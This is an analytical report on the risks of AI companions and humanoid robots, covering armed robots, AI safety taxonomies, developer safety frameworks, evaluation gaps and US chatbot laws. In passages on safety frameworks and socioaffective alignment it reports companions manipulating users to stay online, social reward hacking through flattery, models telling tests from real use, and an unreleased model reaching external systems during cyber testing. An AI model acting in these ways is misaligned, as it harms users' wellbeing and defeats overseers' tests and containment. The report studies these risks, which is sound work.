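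Plans for armed humanoids are clearer than the record of their use so far. Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, has described a future role for its Phantom humanoid in "frontline weaponisation", according to Humanoid Guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*. The Next Web reports that he expects a human to confirm some uses of force but says the robots will need to decide for themselves when time is short. An article in the Chinese army's newspaper in July 2025 discussed how robots might receive permission to fire on a target that a human had verified.

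None of this hardware was originally designed for companionship. Foundation is targeting factories, military bases and possibly combat zones rather than homes, according to eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions* (2026). The demographer Chamie, in *The Rise of Androids Among Human Populations*, treats social "socibots" and military "warbots" as separate kinds of machine. The two could share motors, hands, batteries and balance software, but a companion's soft face and patient voice would be no use in combat.

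Norinco sells a system that lets a human operate the Fuxi robot from a distance, so the robot doesn't have to be fully autonomous. A household humanoid with a similar remote link would be easier to repurpose and more dangerous if someone hijacked it.

### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022 six robot makers (Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) promised in an open letter not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. In the same letter, they predicted that mobile robots would bring great benefit as "companions in our homes". *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022) reprints the letter in full.

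Videos of people strapping guns to commercially available robots prompted the letter, and some of the robots came from companies that signed it. The companies said they would review customers' intended uses "when possible" and look into technical features that could reduce the risk. They also said they did not object to existing technologies that states use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. Fortune (2022) reports that they encouraged other companies to do the same.

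Less than two years later, Chinese state television showed a robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back during a military exercise with Cambodia. The robot visibly carried Unitree's brand name and was apparently off-the-shelf consumer technology, according to AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon*. The research firm Kharon identifies the robots in the broadcast as Unitree's B1 model. The defence publisher Janes reports that the army brought two robot dogs to the exercise, one weighing about 15 kg and the other about 50 kg.

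The footage shows that an army can arm a robot whose maker has pledged not to arm it. Unitree may not have broken its promise, because the army could have bought the robots from a reseller and attached the rifle itself. Austin Wang, whom Kharon quotes, says that new Chinese rules would make it illegal for Unitree to disclose what it knows about the army's use of its robots.

The pledge is somewhat useful, since a company that keeps it won't design a gun mount or advise a customer who wants one. But it binds only the companies that signed, and outsiders can't easily check whether they comply. Technology also moves from military-funded research into commercial robots. Baptista notes that Unitree based its best-selling robot dogs on innovations that the US military had financed.

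### Does mass production make armed robots cheaper?

Wang Yonghua, a researcher at China's Academy of Military Sciences, wrote in November 2025 that humanoids would become widespread on the battlefield only after technical breakthroughs, lower manufacturing costs and industrial-scale production. Foundation hopes to make at least 40,000 robots a year by the end of 2027, and eventually to bring the cost of each below $20,000. Chamie estimates that there were about 10,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, so the production target is ambitious.

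Manufacturers often find that the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time their total output doubles. If each doubling cuts costs by a fraction *L*, then

new cost = old cost × (1 − *L*)^(number of doublings).

Suppose that a humanoid costs $100,000 after the first 10,000 units and that each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%. Going from 10,000 to a million units takes about 6.6 doublings, which brings the cost down to about $23,000. An army would save less, because it needs features that households don't, such as radios that an enemy can't jam and protection from dust. If a military robot also starts at $100,000, with 60% of that going to shared parts, and the other parts don't get cheaper, it would still cost about $54,000.

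The premise is therefore sound in principle, but it applies to humanoid robots in general, and companions may contribute little. If factories and warehouses buy most of the million robots, armies will benefit from cheaper motors and hands even if nobody buys a companion robot. Chinese companies made about 95% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025. A country that banned companion robots would do little to slow the fall in costs elsewhere.

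### Do offenders and armies need companions?

Fraudsters and armies were already effective without AI companions. Scam compounds use ChatGPT, which is not a companion product, and forced workers, whom they don't yet find worth replacing. Armies have drones and missiles. The Next Web contrasts Foundation with European firms that make purpose-built weapons, including one that produces 2,000 cruise missiles a year. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told Reuters that robots with wheels, tracks or four legs would generally be cheaper than humanoids for simple reconnaissance and supply work.

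Decisions about companions should depend on how much harm they add to what would have happened without them. They add little to romance fraud, because an offender can easily give a general model a false identity. A large companion industry might still help offenders by making memory software and lifelike voices cheaper. Most battlefield uses of AI gain nothing from a humanlike personality, so companions add little harm there either.

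Hijacking depends on companies storing users' confidences, which a thief can steal, and on users trusting an AI companion, which a thief can impersonate. Banning dedicated companion apps wouldn't remove this risk, because most people who confide in AI do so on general assistants such as ChatGPT, which can also store conversations. Limiting how long any company may keep intimate conversations would protect more people than banning companion apps.

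Chail could have looked for approval on an internet forum or from a general chatbot, but a user planning a crime is more likely to find agreement in a product designed to be affectionate. In crisis tests by Liao and colleagues, dedicated companions went along with dangerous plans more often than most general assistants did.

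## How the risks fit AI safety taxonomies and developers' frameworks

An AI companion that pleads with a lonely user not to log off could be classified as a defective product, a manipulative product or a threat to human autonomy. The classification matters because AI companies and regulators attach different tests and duties to different kinds of risk, and none to some kinds. Most current risk taxonomies were written with general-purpose models in mind, not companions.

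### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three classes. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the report.

- *Malicious use* is deliberate harm by people who have the help of AI, such as fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and the making of biological or chemical weapons.
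- *Malfunctions* are failures of the system itself. They range from misleading advice to scenarios in which an AI escapes everyone's control.
- *Systemic risks* result from the wide use of capable AI across society and the economy. The two examples are disruption of the labour market and loss of human autonomy.

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, whatever the cause. A model helping someone build a biological weapon is therefore classed as malicious use in the international report and as a systemic risk in EU law.

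Bengio and colleagues discuss companions under systemic risks, in a section on autonomy, which they define as a capacity for self-rule. Autonomy requires *authenticity* (having motives of one's own) and *agency* (being free and able to act on them). Both depend on *competence*, which includes understanding, planning and self-control. A companion could weaken any of these. A user who stays up late because her companion made her feel guilty is acting on a motive it gave her. Someone who wants to use a companion less but can't has lost some agency, and someone who can't choose a birthday present without asking it has lost some competence.

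Bengio and colleagues write that companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of greater loneliness and less social contact. They call the evidence mixed and find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness. They are less careful about dependence, writing that some users have, or are at risk of, "pathological emotional dependence", which involves craving, submission and self-deception. They support this with OpenAI's estimate of heightened attachment among ChatGPT users, which measures none of those things.

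Classing companions as a systemic risk makes sense for dependence, which matters to society mainly because it could affect so many people. But it separates dependence from manipulation, which the report treats as malicious use. A company whose companion pleads with users to stay fits neither category well, because the company isn't a criminal or a hostile state and its product may be working as intended.

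The 2026 edition also limits its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability and drops several topics covered in the first edition (2025), including privacy. The theft of intimate conversations from a companion app therefore has no obvious place in it, although such thefts have already happened and some of the risks it covers are still hypothetical.

### Three other ways to sort the risks

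Companions fit more naturally into the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that Slattery and colleagues first published in 2024. It sorts hundreds of risks from earlier lists into seven domains. One of these, human-computer interaction, covers overreliance and unsafe use, along with loss of human agency and autonomy. Fraud falls under malicious actors, leaks of what users confide under privacy and security, and unreliable replies under the safety and limitations of AI systems.

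The repository also classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system's release. These distinctions are useful for companions because identical replies can have different causes. If a model learned to plead from romantic fiction in its training data, the AI caused the harm unintentionally. If a manager saw that pleading kept people online and told engineers to leave it in, a human caused the harm on purpose. A user reading the transcript couldn't tell which had happened, but a regulator with access to the company's records might.

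*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, a race between companies or armies to deploy AI, accidents caused by poorly run organisations, and rogue AIs that people can't control. Armed humanoids fit the military race. The commercial race could explain why a company would release an affectionate companion before testing it properly. The rogue AI category includes *proxy gaming*, in which a system pursues a measurable stand-in for what its makers wanted. A companion that earns high ratings through flattery does this on a small scale.

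However, a mechanism that can cause a catastrophe can also cause ordinary harm, depending on where the AI is used. Hendrycks and his co-authors were looking for ways that AI could cause disaster, but finding one of their mechanisms in a companion doesn't mean the companion could cause a catastrophe.

Freire and colleagues start from the user's tendency to see AI as human. They group 21 concerns under five headings.

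- *Epistemic* concerns are about misplaced trust in what a system knows.
- *Affective* concerns include excessive attachment and emotional manipulation.
- Concerns about *human agency* include lost skills and reduced autonomy.
- *Normative* concerns include blaming a machine for its maker's decisions.
- *Societal and institutional* concerns include political manipulation and weaker human oversight.

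The researchers say the headings overlap and don't rank the concerns by how common or serious they are. This list is the most detailed of the four on companionship, but it leaves out harm that doesn't depend on anthropomorphism, such as a robot injuring its owner by dropping a kettle.

Freire and colleagues also report an argument by the philosopher Marchegiani that anthropomorphism makes conversational AI likely to undermine users' autonomy. She argues that the AI is likely to give users false beliefs about its human qualities, and that people with these beliefs apply the norms of human relationships where they don't belong, so their actions no longer match their intentions. The argument applies to someone who cancels a holiday to avoid hurting a companion's feelings. It doesn't cover a user who knows exactly what the companion is and still can't bear to be without it, so correcting false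 beliefs would remove only some of the harm.

### OpenAI's framework and persuasion

A *frontier safety framework* is a published policy in which a developer promises to add certain protections before releasing a model whose dangerous capabilities reach set thresholds. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most of the commitments are voluntary.

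In its first framework, a trial version from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It graded each risk from low to critical. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three tracked categories, which no longer include persuasion. The framework covers risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

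OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the change. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointed out that persuasion had not even become a "research category", OpenAI's list of dangers it is still learning to measure. He thought other companies should have copied the original category.

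The critics were right that the change weakened a commitment. Outsiders can see from a framework which result would require a safeguard, whereas an investigation of misuse begins only after the misuse. Limits on political campaigning also don't protect a user whose companion talks her into buying a more expensive subscription. But the old category would not have helped her much either, since OpenAI designed the framework for disasters.

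OpenAI removed persuasion from its voluntary policy, then covered a related risk, harmful manipulation, where regulation called for it. In May 2026, it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit EU rules and a Californian law on frontier AI (OpenAI, 2026). The framework sets risk tiers for harmful manipulation, as it does for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

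The threshold is still very high. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. If a companion with ten million users led to one additional suicide a year for every 100,000 of them, 100 more people would die each year. But because they would die separately, no single incident would come close to 50 deaths.

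eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also preparing another version of its main framework after an unreleased model reached external systems during cyber testing. That incident gives OpenAI a reason to improve how it contains its models, but no particular reason to bring persuasion back into the framework.

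### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the EU code

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a critical capability level for manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and the level remains in the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026). A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably be expected to add harm "at severe scale". The company calls the level exploratory and says research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

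The definition includes changes that happen "over the course of interactions", so it could in principle cover a companion's gradual influence. But Google DeepMind classes manipulation as misuse, which requires someone to be using the model to cause harm. A companion that made millions of people slightly more isolated, without anyone intending it, would not reach the level however persuasive it was.

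In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower tier to its framework, called the tracked capability level, for harm that is significant but not severe. It has set these levels for weapons and for models that might escape human control, and says it may add others. It has not set one for manipulation, although that would be the easiest place in the framework to put companions.

One of Google DeepMind's rules also works less well for companions than for weapons. When deciding whether a release is acceptable, the company may consider whether another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. If there is one, releasing its own model probably adds little risk, because a terrorist looking for the most useful tool could already use the other. But a lonely person often becomes attached to whichever assistant is already on his phone. If that assistant is well designed, a worse one elsewhere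 may never affect him.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy focuses on chemical and biological weapons and on AI that could automate AI research. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but said it did not yet understand these risks well enough to make commitments. The policy in force in 2026 still has no threshold for emotional reliance.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks in their most capable models, including harmful manipulation, which the code describes as strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. The code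 doesn't name emotional reliance, so the company makes the initial judgement about whether to assess it as a risk to public health. The safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models, so a small firm that rents a model and gives it an affectionate persona generally falls outside it.

Capability thresholds are poorly suited to emotional reliance, because a system doesn't have to be very capable to inspire it. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) retells a story about the 1960s program ELIZA. Its creator's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. ELIZA would already have crossed any threshold for the ability to make people confide in a machine. The number of people who use such systems, how long they use them and what companies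 earn from them have changed since then, but none of the frameworks sets a threshold for these.

### Where the four risks fall

The table uses the three classes of the *International AI Safety Report*. The last column lists tests that already exist, whether or not any company has to run them.

| Risk | Taxonomy class | Developer threshold | Available test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable behaviour | Malfunctions, under reliability | None for harmful replies to users; thresholds for misalignment concern loss of human control | Simulated crisis conversations, such as those by Liao and colleagues |
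| Criminal misuse | Malicious use, under crime and manipulation | Manipulation levels at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, for large-scale harm only | Week-long trust experiments, such as the one by Gressel and colleagues |
| Military misuse | Malicious use at most, with no heading of its own | None for armed robots or for recruiting spies through companions | No established public test |
| Asymmetric dependence | Systemic risks, under human autonomy | None | Month-long trials, and the search for overreliance in transcripts by Nguyen and colleagues |

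Tests exist for three of the four risks, so difficulty measuring them doesn't fully explain the lack of thresholds. A company could promise, for example, not to release a companion that does worse in simulated suicide conversations than the model it replaces. It would still have to decide how much worse is too much, but companies make equally uncertain judgements about weapons.

One case can also fall into several rows, as Jaswant Singh Chail's did, and counting such a case under only one would miss most of what went wrong.

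### Military exclusions

Military misuse has the emptiest row partly because governments have excluded military uses from civilian rules. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The United Nations General Assembly limited the mandate of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to non-military uses. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio and colleagues intend as a complement to the panel's work, discusses weapons mainly as something AI could help people build or hack.

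One reason for these exclusions is that governments guard their control of defence, and many would probably have refused to join a scientific panel that inspected their weapons. Another is that international humanitarian law already applies to armies, whatever equipment they use.

The exclusions cause more problems when a product has both civilian and military uses. A humanoid sold to households has to meet EU rules, but if an army buys the same model and uses it only for military purposes, the Act no longer applies. Nobody working under either mandate is responsible for assessing whether civilian products create military risks, such as whether a large market in household robots makes armed ones cheaper, or whether companion conversations could help a foreign intelligence service find recruits.

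### Tests outside the frameworks

Developers test for emotional reliance, but mostly outside their frameworks. They publish the results in *system cards*, the reports released with new models, and in separate safety posts. OpenAI discussed emotional reliance in its 2024 system card for GPT-4o. According to Freire and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers had noticed early testers of the voice mode telling the model things like "This is our last day together."

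In the October 2025 post that described its work with mental health experts, OpenAI went further and said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations that suggested such reliance, its automated test rated 97% of the updated GPT-5's replies as acceptable, up from 50% for the earlier version. However, OpenAI chose the conversations, defined an acceptable reply and built the grader. The test also measures whether the model discourages reliance, not whether users come to rely on it less.

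The companies' rules for model behavior also cover reliance. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to support users' ties to other people and not to encourage isolation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. It says Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Like the similar test for exploitation, this one is hard to apply because the model often has to guess from a few messages what someone would endorse.

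Google DeepMind (2026) tested manipulation on people by randomly assigning them to a version without AI, a model explicitly told to steer them, or a model without that explicit instruction. The researchers measured participants' attitudes before and after, along with their subsequent behavior, to learn how well manipulation works and how often models attempt it. How often models attempt it matters more for companions, since a companion's maker is unlikely to tell it to manipulate anyone. Testing only the instructed model would not have let researchers distinguish a system that can manipulate when asked from one that tends to do so without being explicitly told.

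System cards and behaviour rules can record a bad result without obliging the company to act on it. OpenAI has promised to let personality and behaviour problems block a release, which comes closer to a threshold, but it hasn't published a score for emotional reliance below which it would withhold a model.

### Why tests of single replies miss gradual harm

Most safety tests give a model a message and score its reply. This works well for a request for bomb-making instructions, because the harm is contained in the answer. Such tests are poorly suited to a companion's supportive messages, which can be harmful when repeated. "I'm always here for you" is a kind thing to write to someone whose father has just died, but if a companion writes it every evening to someone who has stopped answering his friends' calls, it may help to isolate him. Nguyen and colleagues argue that supportive replies may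 each be appropriate but can together reinforce withdrawal from other people.

A hypothetical calculation shows how small the effect of each reply could be. Suppose that an evening with a companion makes a user 0.5% less likely to see a friend the next day than she was the day before, and that these reductions compound. After a year, her chance of seeing a friend on a given day has fallen to

0.995³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.16

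of what it was. If she used to see friends three days a week, she now sees them about once a fortnight. Nobody reading a single evening's transcript could detect a change of 0.5%.

Real effects may not compound like this, because a friend might turn up uninvited or the user might get tired of the companion. The month-long trials also found little average change in social health. The calculation shows only that a companion could pass every single-reply test and still have caused serious harm after a year.

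Tests can also miss harm by measuring the wrong quality. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which developers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. A company that made its companion warmer and then repeated those tests would not have detected the increase in errors. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between a model's performance in tests before release and its behaviour in use an *evaluation gap*. The gap may grow, because models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

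Longer conversations with simulated users reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a simulated user has no real friendships that could suffer. Researchers have to observe real users over time or examine their conversation histories to find out how a companion affects their lives.

Software could do some of this work. Nguyen and colleagues found that freely available language models could satisfactorily detect 12 of the 14 behaviours related to overreliance in at least one setup. This is encouraging, though picking the best of several setups overstates performance, and some of the behaviours came from very few users. The researchers suggest that a companion should respond to recurring combinations of behaviours rather than to a single sign, starting with mild measures. For example, missing a companion during a holiday would not trigger a response on its own, but it might if the user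 also gave up on friends and asked the companion to make every decision.

Such a system would have to keep and analyse months of intimate conversation, which is what thieves want. Nguyen and colleagues ran their models on their own computers instead of sending the conversations to an outside company. A companion maker could similarly run the check on the user's phone and send nothing back. The maker would then know less about how its users were doing, but the check could still warn the user.

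### Socioaffective alignment

Even a test that followed users for years would need a standard to judge the companion by. The obvious standard is what the user wants. In AI safety research, a system is *aligned* if it reliably does what people intend or value. Developers usually assume that people have goals before they start using the system, and that these goals stay the same while they use it. The system learns the goals, and people correct its mistakes through feedback.

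Kirk and colleagues argue that a close relationship with an AI undermines both parts of this process. Someone who talks to a companion every day may come to want different things, and may judge the companion more kindly because he is fond of it. They propose socioaffective alignment, which would take account of this influence in both directions. There is also evidence that AI can shift people's views without such fondness. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested.

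A simple example shows how a system that shapes the preferences it is then judged by can satisfy its user and still fail him. Suppose a man wants to spend two evenings a week with his companion and the rest with other people. The companion is so inviting that he spends six. He rates his satisfaction as

10 − |*x* − *p*|,

where *x* is the number of evenings he spends with the companion and *p* the number he wants to spend. At first his rating is 6. Each month, the number he wants moves halfway towards the number he spends.

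| Month | Evenings spent | Evenings wanted | His rating | Rating by his original wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 6 |

The company sees a customer who gets happier every month, although nothing about the service has improved. He has simply become used to it.

Satisfaction alone wouldn't favour this companion, because a less inviting one that took up only two evenings would have a rating of 10 from the start. But if the company adds a point for every evening of use, the two companions tie at 12 in the first month, and the inviting one leads by 14 to 12 in the second. Valuing time spent therefore gives the company a reason to change what the man wants.

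Kirk and colleagues call this kind of behaviour *social reward hacking*. In ordinary reward hacking, a system finds an unintended way to score well, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so it can clean up the mess. In the social version, an AI uses flattery, affection or other social cues to raise a short-term measure such as ratings or time spent, while harming the user's long-term wellbeing. They think it may be most worrying when nobody intends it, because people have no reason to guard against a friend the way they would against a swindler.

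The hardest objection is that good relationships change people too. A man who wanted to go out every night at 25 may marry, have children and come to love staying in. It would be absurd to treat his earlier wish as the true one and conclude that his wife has failed him. Similarly, the man with the companion may have discovered that he never liked parties. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish legitimate changes in preference from undue influence.

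How the change came about is a better guide than his original wish. One test is whether he would still want six evenings after a month without the companion. Another is whether he would still want them after learning that the company gained from each extra evening. Neither test is decisive, since people also miss bad habits, but a preference that survives both is more plausibly his own. Kirk and colleagues suggest tools to help users recognise patterns in the relationship that they wouldn't endorse if they knew about them. A modest example would be a monthly note such as "You wanted two evenings in March and spent six in June."

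They also describe three dilemmas within a person, each linked to a basic psychological need.

- *Present and future selves.* A companion can write a difficult message for someone or help her learn to write it. The first is pleasant now, and the second builds competence.
- *Self and system.* A companion that knows its user well can help her choose, but the better it guides her, the harder it is to say whose choice it was. This concerns autonomy.
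- *AI and human relationships.* A companion can ease the need to belong and also make people less willing to put up with one another.

The answers to these questions depend on the user, so a companion that always challenged its users would be as badly aligned as one that always indulged them. A 15-year-old, for example, has far more reason to sacrifice comfort for growth than a person with a week to live.

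The proposal offers a framework for asking questions and calls for studies of real people in ordinary life to answer them. Kirk's later trial of warm and cold chatbots partly answers them. It also complicates the example above, because it suggests that ratings may sometimes fall as attachment grows. A company could use this pattern as a warning.

### Consumer protection or loss of control?

People who work on AI safety disagree about how much the risks of companions should concern them. On one view, companions are a matter for consumer protection, like gambling machines or diet pills. A bad companion can hurt many people, but lawsuits, regulators and newspapers can correct it, and the harm in the meantime won't threaten humanity's survival. Nobody could correct an engineered pandemic in the same way. The frameworks reflect this priority, which doesn't imply that developers are indifferent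 to other harms. Google DeepMind says its other policies address risks that its framework leaves out.

A practical argument for this view is that a threshold is useful because crossing it is rare and has serious consequences. If a framework treated every affectionate chatbot as an emergency, staff would get constant warnings and learn to ignore them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) takes the opposing view that people could lose control of their future gradually, without a noticeable disaster and without any AI seizing power or wanting to. Economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight, and create and share ideas. AI could take over more and more of these roles. As institutions came to need people less, people would have less power to make the institutions serve them, and each institution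 could weaken human influence over the others.

Companions could contribute to gradual disempowerment through culture. If millions of people got their ideas, comfort and sense of what is normal from AI systems, companies or the systems themselves would shape what people wanted and voted for. Attachment could also make a bad system harder to withdraw, as the protests over GPT-4o suggested. Kulveit and his co-authors fear a society in which people need AI-run institutions that don't need them, and a companion's user already has a similar one-sided dependence on a small scale.

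But this resemblance doesn't show that companions would help cause disempowerment. To do so, they would have to change people's views substantially, push many people in a similar direction and last long enough for institutions to change. There is some evidence for the first step and very little for the others. Even the first step is complicated by a study that Freire and colleagues cite, in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with feelings were, if anything, slightly less likely to. An affectionate companion may therefore have less influence over opinions than a dry but competent assistant.

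Bengio and colleagues similarly call it "highly speculative" that individual losses of autonomy could build up until they disrupt society, and they say researchers have no good way to measure such a process. Two of Kulveit's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, were in the report's writing group, so its writers knew the idea. The main forces in Kulveit's argument, such as the replacement of human workers, would also continue without companion apps.

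The case for working on companions depends on how much good a given effort would do, whether or not gradual disempowerment is a real risk. Suppose that spending $1 million on preventing an AI catastrophe reduced the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, that would save eight lives on average. If the same money paid for better crisis tests and prevented ten suicides, it would do slightly more good for people alive today, even though extinction is far worse than any harm from a chatbot. If spending it on catastrophe prevention instead reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million, that would save 8,000 lives on average, and the crisis tests would look like a poor investment. Nobody has a good estimate of either effect, and counting future generations would strengthen the case for preventing extinction.

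The two causes may also compete less than the dispute suggests. Freire and colleagues report both sides of a related argument. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues claim that influential plans for governing AI can draw attention away from present harms. But in an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe without becoming less worried about current harms. This is good evidence that ordinary people can worry about both at once. We can infer little from it about a company's safety team or a research budget, where an hour or a dollar spent on one problem isn't available for another.

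Much of the work calls for different people, because designing how a companion says goodbye requires expertise in areas such as child psychology, while other risks require expertise in biosecurity or in protecting models from theft. The clearest overlap is in measuring slow changes. A company that followed a sample of willing users for a year, and compared what they wanted at the start and end, would learn whether its companion was isolating them. It would also collect some of the first evidence on whether AI gradually changes what large numbers of people want.

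## Laws and design measures aimed at companions

Legislators have begun to regulate harms that developers' own frameworks mostly leave out. By the end of July 2026, 16 US states had passed laws on chatbots, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's technology commission (JCOTS). California and New York have each passed a general law and then a stricter one for minors.

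| Law | In force | Who it protects | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | All users | Disclosure, crisis protocol |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | All users, with extra duties towards known minors | Disclosure, crisis protocol, annual reports from July 2027 |
| California, Adam's Law | January 2027, with most duties from July 2027 | Children | Risk assessments, time limits, parental controls, limits on what a companion may say |
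| New York, Article 48 | January 2027 | Minors, and anyone whose age the company hasn't established | Ban on twelve "unsafe" features |

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that the chatbot gave him information about the method he used, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

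These laws mainly address malfunction and dependence. They do little about fraudsters, who have no reason to comply, and nothing about armies.

The effect of these laws depends first on which products they cover. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines a companion, for the purposes of Article 47, as a system designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue. It exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. The maker of a general assistant could argue that its product is exempt, although most people who seek companionship from AI seem to use such assistants.

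California's law instead defines companion chatbots by what they can do, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship. New York's second law goes further and covers almost any chatbot that can hold an open-ended conversation. JCOTS also concludes that policy shouldn't distinguish companions from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship. This approach fits the evidence on how people use chatbots better than New York's 2025 definition does.

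### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

*N.Y. General Business § 1702* requires companies to tell every user that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours after that. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, but known minors must always get one, along with a reminder every three hours to take a break. Like California's rule for adults, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has an exception, requiring disclosure unless it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI.

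Disclosure can counter deception, such as the companion Day's claim to be human, but users who already know they are talking to an AI have no false belief to correct. In a post quoted by Knox and colleagues, the Replika user who worried about who would look after his companion began by acknowledging that she was "an AI, a program, a machine". Another user, quoted in Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025), wrote, "I don't doubt the reality of my relationship with her." In the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, people who knew they were using an AI still became sadder to part from the warm one.

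That trial also found that a month with a warm chatbot made people more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. A notice that a companion isn't human doesn't address this belief, because someone can accept the notice and still think the companion has feelings. Adam's Law comes closer to addressing it by requiring companies to take reasonable measures to stop companions from claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion when they talk to children.

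The three-hour interval is also too long to reach many people, since, according to OpenAI, fewer than 2% of teenagers on ChatGPT chat for longer than that without a break. More frequent reminders would reach more users, but people may stop noticing them. A company could test this by randomly varying when users see the reminder, then comparing how long they keep chatting and whether they are less attached some months later.

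### Crisis protocols

A crisis protocol is meant to stop a malfunction when it is most dangerous. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, and to refer them to a crisis service. SB 243 requires companies to have a similar protocol and publish its details. Adam's Law also requires companies to take certain steps, which can include telling a parent, when a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm.

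There is good evidence that companions need such protocols, but much less evidence that the required ones work. In the simulated suicide conversations described earlier, even the best assistants showed some harmful behaviour in nearly half of cases. In October 2026, the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards, and found that it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. That finding comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), which argues for stricter regulation.

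From July 2027, California will require companies to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year, but this count won't show whether their protocols are improving. If a company's total doubles, twice as many users may have been in danger, the software may have become better at detecting them, or it may have begun to flag people who weren't in danger, such as those quoting song lyrics. The count also leaves out everyone the software missed. If regulators ran the same simulated conversations on every product each year, they could compare companies and see whether any were getting worse.

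The protocols focus on harm to the user, so they are only partly relevant to a case like Jaswant Singh Chail's. His statement that he would probably die might have triggered a referral, but his plan to kill the Queen would not have. Adam's Law requires measures to stop companions from encouraging violence against others, but Chail, at 19, would have been too old to be protected by it.

### Age limits

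In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations, as CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* reports. Eleven months later he signed Adam's Law, which lets children use companions on stricter terms. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the default settings limit a child to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. They also turn off notifications and memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions to the memory rule from the age of 16. Only a parent can change these settings.

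Time limits could interrupt a long crisis conversation or a night of compulsive use, but they won't help a teenager who is deeply attached to a companion after using it for only ten minutes a day.

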